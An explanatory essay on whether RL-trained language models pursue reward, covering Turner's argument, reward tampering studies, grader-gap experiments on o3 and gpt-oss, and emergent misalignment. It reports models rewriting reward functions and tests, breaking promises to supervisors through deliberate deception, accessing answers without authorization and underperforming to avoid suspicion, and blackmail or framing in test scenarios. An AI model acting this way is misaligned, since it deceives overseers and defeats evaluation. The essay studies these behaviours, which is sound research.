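*Reward is not the optimization target* makes two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that reward doesn't become an agent's goal just because the agent was trained by reinforcement learning. The two-number policy is enough to establish this. The stronger claim is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". An example of a simple policy can't establish that, and the story about the robot only makes it plausible. Steven Byrnes, who largely agreed with the essay, said in the discussion that he would have written that such an agent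 won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

Ringer similarly overstates the case when he writes that, because a trained model doesn't see the reward, its goal obviously won't be to get more of it. People can want things they have never seen. A student can work for an exam result that arrives months after the course ends, and a model that has learned how training works could in principle choose its answers to get a high score, even though it never receives the score.

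### Had anyone made this mistake?

Several researchers thought Turner was correcting an error that few experts made. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in the comments that he had once changed his mind in a similar way, but that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. He referred to an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose reason for expecting agents to pursue reward does not depend on definitions.

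Christiano argues that a policy of choosing whatever will probably lead to reward tends to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Suppose human raters prefer the right answer to 95 questions out of 100 and a wrong answer to the other 5. A model that always tries to be right will please them 95 times, but one that works out what they will prefer can please them 100 times, so gradient descent should gradually favour it. Byrnes replied that a model might meet the ordinary cases first and come to care about the task, and that a clever enough model might then avoid the experiences that would change it. Christiano thought this would work only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition.

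The two sides disagree about what training does, and neither side's argument depends on the word "reward". Someone who expects reward-seeking for Christiano's reason is predicting which mechanism training will produce, not confusing an ultimate explanation with a proximate one.

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented that the 2019 paper already contained the basic point. Its account of deceptive alignment, for example, depends on training reinforcing a model whose objective is not the reward. He thought that whether to call reward an "objective" was a question of terminology. Turner partly agreed but replied that people kept telling him the point was obvious and then making the mistake.

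Nobody has counted how common the mistake is. Turner's best evidence is his own case, since he completed a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning while believing that trained agents try to maximize reward. Ringer says he also misunderstood this, though he thinks most alignment researchers who talk this way are using shorthand. At least some well-informed people have taken the shorthand literally, which is reason enough to be careful with it even if most experts never did.

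As an exercise, Ringer takes the familiar argument that people can be fooled into approving of bad answers, and that models trained with human ratings will exploit this "so they can get more reward". Without the reference to wanting reward, it becomes two separate arguments. One is that raters sometimes approve of misleading answers, so training makes such answers more likely, whatever the model wants. The other is that training produces a model with its own goal, closely connected with approval, and that the model deceives people to achieve it. Only the second argument needs evidence that the model has a goal.

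### Systems that do consult reward

Turner later added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't have the agent plan ahead. Other systems use estimates of reward while they are choosing what to do. AlphaZero plays out possible continuations of a game in advance, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u

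Here Q is the average estimated result of the positions the move leads to, and u is a bonus for moves the search has not explored much. AlphaZero's reward is winning, so an explanation of how it chooses a move does have to mention expected reward. Even here, the system's own estimate guides the choice, so if the network overrates a position, the search will head for it anyway.

A simpler case is software that has a language model write, say, sixteen answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The software as a whole selects for high reward-model scores, but the language model may not have high scores as a goal.

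Critics have also pointed out that a model-free method can train a policy that does respond to reward. Suppose one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates occasionally swap. A policy like the one with two numbers learns to pull the better lever. After a swap, it keeps pulling the same lever until further training slowly changes its numbers.

Now suppose that the policy is a network with a memory, and that its input includes the payouts it has received. Training can teach it to notice when the levers have swapped. Each failure is four times as likely if they have swapped (80%) as if they haven't (20%). If the network starts by giving a swap a 1 in 100 chance, the odds are 1 to 99. After three failures in a row they are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99, so it should then try the other lever. It can do this with its parameters frozen.

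The training rule is the same in both cases, but only the second policy changes its behaviour when the rewards change. So we can't tell from the name of the training algorithm whether a policy pursues reward. We have to know what information the policy receives and how it learned to use that information.

Another reply to Turner is that developers do want high reward, or at least high scores on their tests, and discard training methods that don't deliver it. They also value methods that are cheap to run and work on many different tasks, but they push for higher reward deliberately. This weakens Turner's point about learners that don't try everything, because developers will look for methods that explore better. It also adds another layer of selection, by people who have intentions. But the models need not share the developers' wish for high reward. A method that developers kept because its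 models score well could produce models that care about the tasks, the scores, or neither.

### Models that have read about reward

In 2025, Turner withdrew an argument from his original essay. He had asked why an agent early in its training should have any thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. An agent that tidies up in a blue room might as well have thoughts about keeping the wall blue. This argument made sense for an agent that starts with random parameters, but it doesn't hold for a language model, which has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, including textbooks, papers and forum posts about AI systems that try to maximize reward.

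Such a model may already be inclined to produce reasoning like "this is what the grader will want". If that reasoning leads to a high score, training will strengthen it along with everything else that contributed to the score. Turner said he hadn't properly understood language models in 2022, although he had noted at the time that he hadn't analysed what pretraining would change.

He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he used to, for three reasons. First, language models already have the concept of reward when they start reinforcement learning. Second, they have been trained on claims that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may behave that way once they regard themselves as clever AIs. Third, giving language models the priorities people want them to have has been easier than he expected, and those could include a priority on reward if someone chose to train it.

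He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. He defines a *reward optimizer* as a model that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A model could meet this definition without containing any representation of reward, so the term describes an as-if goal.

To make the prediction testable, Turner said he would admit he was wrong if someone published a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in a variety of settings. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that told the system to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A second, stricter prediction is about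 whether this would still happen in a model that had not picked up the idea from text about AI.

The requirement about influencing the signal makes the test narrower than the definition. A model could work out what its grader likes and supply exactly that, at the expense of the task, without ever interfering with the grading. It would meet Turner's definition but might well fail his test. Turner admits that nobody knows how to test reliably for reward optimization without tampering, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

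### Two meanings of reward hacking

By 2025, language models had become notorious for *reward hacking*, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. He answered that the term covers both *specification gaming* and *reward optimization*. In specification gaming, a model gets a high score through an unintended solution. The usual example is a model that is supposed to write a working function but instead writes the answers to the tests into its code. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner said that nearly all the behavior people had observed was specification gaming, whereas his essay was about reward optimization.

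The distinction is useful, but it combines two questions. Specification gaming is a kind of behaviour, and reward optimization is a kind of motive. A model can have either motive for either behaviour:

| | It expects a higher score | It has another reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes the test answers into its code** | It cares about the grader's verdict | It takes passing the tests to be the task |
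| **Rewrites the reward function** | It cares about the number | It thinks the function is broken and that repairing it would help |

The frequency of specification gaming is neither proof of reward optimization nor evidence against it. Some cases are also hard to classify. A model asked to make a function run faster reportedly altered the timer to show zero. One could regard the timer as part of the scoring mechanism, or as an instrument that feeds information into it, like a camera.

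A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether reward is its goal. Turner lists several possible explanations for a model writing, "To get higher reward, I should do X." The model could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, as when a person says that an essay "scored points", or imitating the way AIs reason in texts it has read. It could also want the reward in order to achieve something else, or for its own sake. To find out, researchers need experiments that change what a model believes about its reward without changing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach.

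### 8 trials or 45

Turner's main evidence that trained models don't pursue the reward signal is a 2024 study from Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattering a user's political views and eventually by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access, for the first time, to the code that calculated its reward. Turner writes that it modified the reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

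The rate of tampering in the study was higher, about 0.14% rather than 0.02%. In 32,768 trials, the model that had gone through the whole series rewrote its reward function 45 times. In 7 of those cases, it also changed the tests that could have revealed the rewrite. Turner's figure is close to the count for this smaller group.

Tampering was still very rare, so the correction doesn't overturn his reading. But a comparison model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, when one would expect about 137 cases at a rate of 0.14%. Experience with milder kinds of gaming had evidently made tampering more likely, even though the researchers never rewarded tampering itself.

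The study is weak evidence about whether the models wanted reward. A model that wanted reward might still leave the code alone because it didn't notice the opportunity, or because other training had taught it not to touch such files. Turner describes the reward function in the experiment as clearly broken, so a model that rewrote it might have been trying to repair it. The researchers set out to encourage gaming, so the 45 cases are also a poor guide to how often ordinary training would lead to tampering.

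### What the engineers had in mind

A third mistake is to confuse the training objective with what the engineers wanted. "We trained it to write correct code" usually means that the engineers wanted correct code and rewarded programs that passed certain tests. If the model writes the test answers into its program, the reward may have favoured that, in which case the failure is one of outer alignment.

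In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses the story of King Midas to distinguish the intention from the objective. A genie grants Midas's wish that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turn to gold as well. Van Roy's point is that the king specified his preferences inaccurately and got what he specified.

The genie story makes that point well, but it can lead readers to mistake the reward function for the model's goal. The genie "optimizes according to the specification", so it knows the wish and carries it out. A trained model usually isn't given the reward function as an instruction. The reward function affects the model only through the updates, which may leave it with some other goal or with none. A genie that fit training would never have heard the wish and would only have formed a habit of doing whatever previous kings had approved of.

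Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally compare a *true* reward function, which represents what the designers want, with a *proxy*, which is what they actually optimize. The proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that designers usually can't get an unhackable proxy simply by leaving things out of the proxy.

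Training can raise a proxy reward and leave the owner worse off, even when the reward counts only things the owner wants. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the kitchen and the bedroom, and each is worth 1 on any day the robot cleans it. The engineer writes a reward that counts only the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the bedroom, every day, gets a reward of 0 and is worth 1 a day to the owner. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every other day, gets an average reward of 1/2 a day and is worth 1/2 a day to the owner. If training replaces the first policy with the second, the average reward rises from 0 to 1/2, while the robot's worth to the owner falls from 1 to 1/2 a day.

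This definition of reward hacking compares two reward functions and the policies they would favour. It applies equally whether the robot cares about kitchens, cares about its score, or repeats a fixed sequence of movements. The engineers can accurately say, "We wanted both rooms clean, and our reward counted only the kitchen," but they would have to study the robot to say what it wants.

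## What do experiments show about whether models pursue their grader?

An assistant that wants to help its user will write programs that work, and so will one that wants a high score from its grader, if the grader checks that they work. As long as the grader rewards good service, the two behave alike and earn the same reward, so we can't tell them apart in ordinary use, and training can't favor one over the other.

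This is the red-door problem again, but there is no obvious counterpart to a blue door. Engineers can add harder and more varied tasks, but a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will do well on those too.

### Reasoning about the game from outside it

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some of them write about graders. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this in the reasoning model o3. They use *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. In one test, o3 was told not to use code. It considered whether anyone would see if it did, concluded that they would, and decided to comply.

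Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Over this stretch, the rate at which the model remarked during alignment tests that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming became more common while the chains of thought stayed about the same length.

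The later alignment training had mixed effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons. In a test that gave the model a motive to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the assistant's turns.

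These chains of thought are only suggestive evidence, because a model can reason about its grader and still do what the user asked, or try to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

### A hint about the score

In a more direct test, what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user asks for. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the same o3 training, describes a very simple example. The model is instructed to give a number and told whether it should be odd or even, but a stray field in the prompt indicates a reward for disobeying the odd-or-even instruction. Late in the capabilities training, the model followed the hint more often than it had early on, and more often than the released o3 does.

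The model also followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but not about a "cost" or a "loss", so it was responding to what the words mean. It even decoded a hint written in an obscure, hard-to-read programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a person would read its reasoning. It sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff.

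A model that obeys the user in such tests may still be trying to please a grader, because it may treat the grader in its prompt as a clue about some other grader behind the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example of a model that sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. GPT-5.5 similarly treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

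### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a script that scores a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. High scores alone don't count as reward-seeking, since a model can earn them through a habit that wouldn't change in response to new information about the grader. In their experiments, they changed the model's beliefs by training it instead of putting claims in its prompt.

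The researchers gave the model this information by *finetuning* it, which means training it further, on thousands of invented documents such as textbooks, memos and news articles. One set might describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that use double quotation marks. After such training, a model can report the claim when asked and may also act on it, which is all "belief" has to mean here. The documents covered only what various parties reward or prefer, and didn't show AI systems acting on those preferences, because the model might simply have copied them.

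Teaching a model one belief at a time didn't reveal whom it was trying to please. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model that cares only about users might learn that graders reward comprehensions and infer that users like them too.

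Each experiment therefore sets the grader, G, against an opposing authority, D. One copy of the model learns that G rewards a feature *f* while D prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* (G prefers *f*, D prefers ¬*f*) − rate of *f* (G prefers ¬*f*, D prefers *f*)

Suppose the feature is double quotation marks and the opposing authority is the users. A model that always follows the grader uses double quotes 100% of the time in one copy and never in the other, so its gap is 100 points. A model that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model that uses double quotes out of habit, regardless of what it has learned about anyone's preferences, has a gap of 0.

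Besides users, the opposing authorities were OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU "Digital Code Clarity Act". The Act served as a control because a coding model should have little reason to think about it. The features were the style of quotation marks, the choice between comprehensions and ordinary loops, and the choice between two ways of handling errors. These are matters of taste, so the model had no independent reason to favour either side.

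The researchers converted the rates to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), before averaging over features, because a rate close to 0 or 100% has little room to move. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and so does going from 1% to about 8%.

### Checks on models with known dispositions

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, because nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model tries to please. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to please users, one to please the grader, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on list comprehensions.

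The user-pleasing version partly failed. On the other three sets of tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate tests had shown that this version learned its role least well, though its training did move the gap towards users. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a single gap is an unreliable guide to whom a model serves, and that changes in the gap are more informative.

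Another check used two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded the models when their code passed automatic tests, without checking how it passed, and they had learned to alter the test files. On list comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's gap from 33 to 86 points, but Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less strongly.

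The invented documents never mentioned altering test files. If training had taught gpt-oss-120b only that trick, the model would have had no reason to switch to list comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them. The larger gap suggests that training on one kind of cheating had made it more responsive to graders in general.

### A promise about a tool

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four *checkpoints*, or saved copies, from o3's capabilities training. They made 36 finetuned models from each and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against the leadership, or either of them against EU law. A general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described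 would have shown up in those comparisons too.

The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown.

They also ran a version about honesty, using a test called Broken Promises Coding. The model needs a restricted tool to finish its task, but to get the necessary rights, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

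| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before the finetuning, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The large change was in the other copy, which nearly always kept its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents said the developers' leadership wanted the task finished. Whether the late checkpoint lied depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader.

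In one chain of thought, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. The researchers picked this example by hand, but a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, also gave a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

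### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might simply make more use of the documents. On ten of the tasks, the share of the longest chains of thought that mentioned the documents' contents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. When Højmark and colleagues counted only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of those ten tasks, so the comparison rests on very little data.

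The invented claims may also differ in how believable they are. An automatic grader that checks quotation marks is more plausible than OpenAI executives who care about them, and the difference might seem greater to a model with more experience of graders. To test this, the researchers asked checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents looked. The late checkpoint's ratings were slightly lower for every authority, with no clear shift in the grader's favour. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since the ratings a model gives when asked may not reflect what it absorbs in training. They have not yet set the grader against an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

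A more basic worry is that finetuning produces a new model, while the conclusions are about the old one. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by the researchers, says that they never compared the two broadly on unrelated prompts. It also describes a case in which the method had an unintended effect. When they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a test, the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer clever enough to do well.

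The document training may have had a side effect in the main experiments too. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to alter test files, but after that training it did so in only 2% of runs, the same as the ordinary model given the same training. It still made an impossible test pass more often than the ordinary model did, in 39% of runs against 16%, by writing the required answer into its program. The training did not remove the model's tendency to cheat but may have changed how it cheated.

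The o3 results also come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training the released model received. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation. A model might track its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training and still attend to the user in ordinary conversation.

### Signs of the grader inside Claude

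Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that early versions of the model speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of being graded in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

*Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports Anthropic's claim that the model's awareness of tests did not affect its behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, partly because the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model and may share its assumptions.

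Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resemble real use. The researchers then *steered* the model, altering its internal activity to suppress the representation of being graded. This changed how the model communicated in coding tasks and lowered its reward, so the representation had been helping to cause some of the rewarded behaviour.

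A claim about a represented goal needs this kind of evidence, but here the evidence supports only a modest claim. Steering mainly changed habits of style and presentation, and most of the awareness looked like a passive expectation of being graded. A model may expect to be graded without working to please the grader. As Højmark and colleagues point out, these findings concern awareness of graders and don't directly measure reward-seeking.

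### As an end or as a means

A model may seek its grader's approval as an end in itself (a *terminal* reward-seeker) or to protect something else, such as an objective that training would otherwise change (an *instrumental* reward-seeker). The deceptively aligned system that Hubinger and colleagues describe is instrumental. Both kinds would change their behaviour if they learned that the grader rewards something new, so we can't use the grader gap to tell them apart.

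Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers could behave very differently once the grader is gone. An instrumental one would be free to pursue its own objective, while a terminal one would have lost what it was aiming at, and its behaviour would be hard to predict. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers current cases more likely to be terminal. It suggests testing this by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. A model that seeks approval only as a means should lose interest in a grader that can't affect its long-term goal.

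Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about whether the existing evidence already favours the terminal kind. One argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unlikely to follow such a crude hint, because that would reveal its misalignment. One of the researchers replied that the model had been through only capabilities training, where pursuing reward directly worked well and looking bad wasn't penalised. The researcher added that the model might also reason, correctly, that developers wouldn't retrain it heavily over a toy example. This researcher doubted that a model of that generation was coherently pursuing a secret goal, but thought that nobody could yet tell the two kinds apart in practice.

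*Demand characteristics* proposes an explanation that involves no misaligned goal, as an alternative to scheming, in which a model deceives its developers to serve a hidden goal. Psychologists use the phrase for cues that lead people in an experiment to guess what the experimenter expects. The post suggests that a language model has read about reward models and alignment tests, so it tries to work out what the testers are looking for, and reinforcement learning strengthens the habit because it happens to earn reward. A model that acts on such guesses would still have a grader gap and count as reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' definition, so the dispute is over what causes the behaviour.

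### Do the results meet Turner's test?

None of these experiments meets Turner's test, which requires a model to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and to try to influence the reward signal. The 87% figure is above his threshold, but the model broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. It gave up honesty and the leadership's approval, and it didn't interfere with the grading.

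Reward and the task don't conflict in the experiments on coding style either, because a program works equally well with single or double quotation marks. They do conflict in the request for an odd or even number, but that is one artificial situation. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

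Some models have tried to deceive or probe their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. These cases come closer to what Turner had in mind, but they don't show how often either model would choose reward at the expense of the task. His stricter prediction was about models that had not picked up the idea of seeking reward from text. It remains untested, since all these models learned from vast amounts of text.

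The experiments don't affect Turner's weaker claim, that reward doesn't become a model's goal just because training used it. They do count against the broader claim that people sometimes take from his essay, that trained models don't pursue reward. In o3, a tendency to side with the grader grew during ordinary capabilities training. Finished models can have this tendency too. OpenAI's public release of gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points in the grader's favour before Redwood trained it to cheat, although the absolute size of a gap may partly reflect how believable the documents were.

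## When is it a mistake to say that a model has a trait because training favoured it?

A trait can grow during training because it comes with something else that earns reward, and a model can end up with a trait simply because nothing removed it. In either case, it is a mistake to say that the model has the trait because training favoured it. OpenAI's o3, for example, came to side with its grader more often during training that aimed only at capabilities. Training may well have favoured this tendency, but the tendency could also have grown alongside something else that earned reward. Evolutionary biologists have argued for decades about how often they overlook such explanations for animals' traits.

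### Mosaics under a dome

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Its great dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space, or *spandrel*. Any dome set on four such arches leaves four of these spaces, and at St Mark's artists decorated each one with a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

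In biology, a spandrel, or by-product, is a trait that exists because it comes with something else. Gould and Lewontin complained that their colleagues neglected such traits, and compared these colleagues to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thinks we have noses so that we can wear spectacles.

Gould and Lewontin argue that the mistake starts when a biologist divides an organism into separate traits and explains each one as the best design for some purpose. The human chin, for example, results from the way two growing regions of the jaw interact, though it looks like a trait that needs its own purpose. If a trait seems badly designed, the biologist calls it a compromise with some other trait, so adaptation still explains it. If one adaptive explanation fails, the biologist looks for another.

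One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before there were eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. Later they attacked the dummy less and their mates hardly at all. Barash argued that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs appear. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might have recognized the dummy from the first visit. Barash could have tested their suggestion by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs had appeared.

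When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males didn't attack their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in that species, so a jealous male would risk losing a mate he couldn't easily replace. They concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider other kinds of explanation:

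- Chance can make a gene variant universal in a population.
- A trait can change because it develops together with another. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* probably came with the growth of its head and hind legs.
- Selection can happen without producing an adaptation, and an organism can fit its surroundings without selection having caused the fit.
- Several designs can work equally well, so that history determines which one a species has.
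- An organism can find a use for a structure that arose for other reasons. *Tyrannosaurus* may well have used its front legs for something, but that wouldn't explain why they shrank.

### What the adaptationists replied

Ernst Mayr answered in 1983 that all these alternatives ultimately involve natural selection, so Gould and Lewontin had described a better adaptationist programme rather than a rival to it. Biologists who calculate which design would be best for an organism made the related point that they already include constraints on what the organism can be like in their models, and work out what selection would do within those constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, Daniel Dennett and Richard Dawkins also value the emphasis on adaptation because it answers the theological argument that living things must have had a designer.

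Philosophers have since separated three claims that people used to treat as one. *Empirical* adaptationism is the claim that selection alone is enough to explain most traits. *Methodological* adaptationism is the claim that the best way to study a trait is to look for an adaptation first. *Explanatory* adaptationism is the claim that adaptation is the most important thing for evolutionary biology to explain. One can accept any of these and reject the others without contradiction.

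In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick argues that only the explanatory claim counts as adaptationism. She gives the example of an imaginary animal that runs on its hind legs. Long hind legs make it faster, while long front legs get in the way. But all four legs grow to the same length, so selection favours four long legs over four short ones.

Selection for long hind legs explains why the animal's front legs are long rather than short. But the way its legs develop explains why it doesn't have long hind legs and short front ones. Selection can't explain that, because the combination never appeared. Novick argues that a biologist who says simply that selection explains the animal's legs has judged the first question more important than the second, and no experiment could confirm that judgement. She thinks biologists should abandon adaptationism altogether, but says that her paper doesn't fully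 defend that conclusion.

I find the distinction between the two questions more useful for AI than the dispute about the label. The reward for passing a test may explain why a model cheats on the test rather than failing it, but that doesn't mean the reward also explains why the same model would blackmail someone.

### Seeds, leftovers and inheritance

Naomi Saphra gave an early version of this warning for machine learning in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She criticized researchers, including herself, for explaining patterns in finished networks without looking at how those patterns developed. She compared such explanations to folk tales about how the leopard got its spots. Most of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives have counterparts in training, and researchers have since documented several of them.

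Chance affects a training run through the *random seed*, the number that determines the run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Saphra and colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the classifiers fell into distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of text differently. They suspected that runs were getting trapped in different regions, but one cluster might just have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints from earlier in training showed that models near the centre of either cluster had become more firmly part of it over time, though some others did move to the better cluster. The training objective can't explain the difference between clusters, because it was the same in every run.

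A trait can also be left over from an earlier stage of training. Saphra suggested that some features of a network might be like the human tailbone, useful early in training and unused by the end. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write code with undisclosed security holes, which on its own makes these models give harmful or deceptive answers on many unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards, models could pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the earlier training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The later training had failed to remove those answers, though nothing in it favoured them.

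Models learn associations from their training text. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, created such an association on purpose. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 invented documents in which AI systems that game their tests also prefer *consequentialist* answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. When they then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to game coding tests, it became much more likely to give consequentialist answers. Neither step alone had much effect. The reward was for passing tests, and it favoured consequentialism only through the association the model had learned from the documents.

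Architecture imposes constraints too. Most language models receive text as tokens instead of letters, which probably explains many of their mistakes in counting a word's letters better than what training favoured does. One could check this by training a similar model on single characters, much as biologists compare lineages with and without a constraint.

The remaining case is a trait that is a by-product of other learned traits. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and proposes a radiator as a model of how it works. The scientist would get the mechanism wrong, because people designed the bulb to give light. Elber-Dorozko is criticising neuroscientists who train a network to do something that people can do, such as playing chess, and assume that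 the brain does it the same way. Someone who finds an alarming trait in a trained model and looks for the reward that produced it may be making a similar mistake.

### 103 problems with the wrong tests

The best-studied candidate for such a by-product is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to game coding tests also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

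Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to expect wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. A model could still pass by making its program exit before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs into the code. The prompt hinted at these tricks. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

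The researchers then gave the models situations that had nothing to do with programming tests. In one, the model learns that a company is about to introduce a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the launch. In another, it works as a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could frame one. An automated auditor also tried 101 other scenarios. Jose and Stastny combined the results into a misalignment score, which rose as the models began to cheat and ended between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

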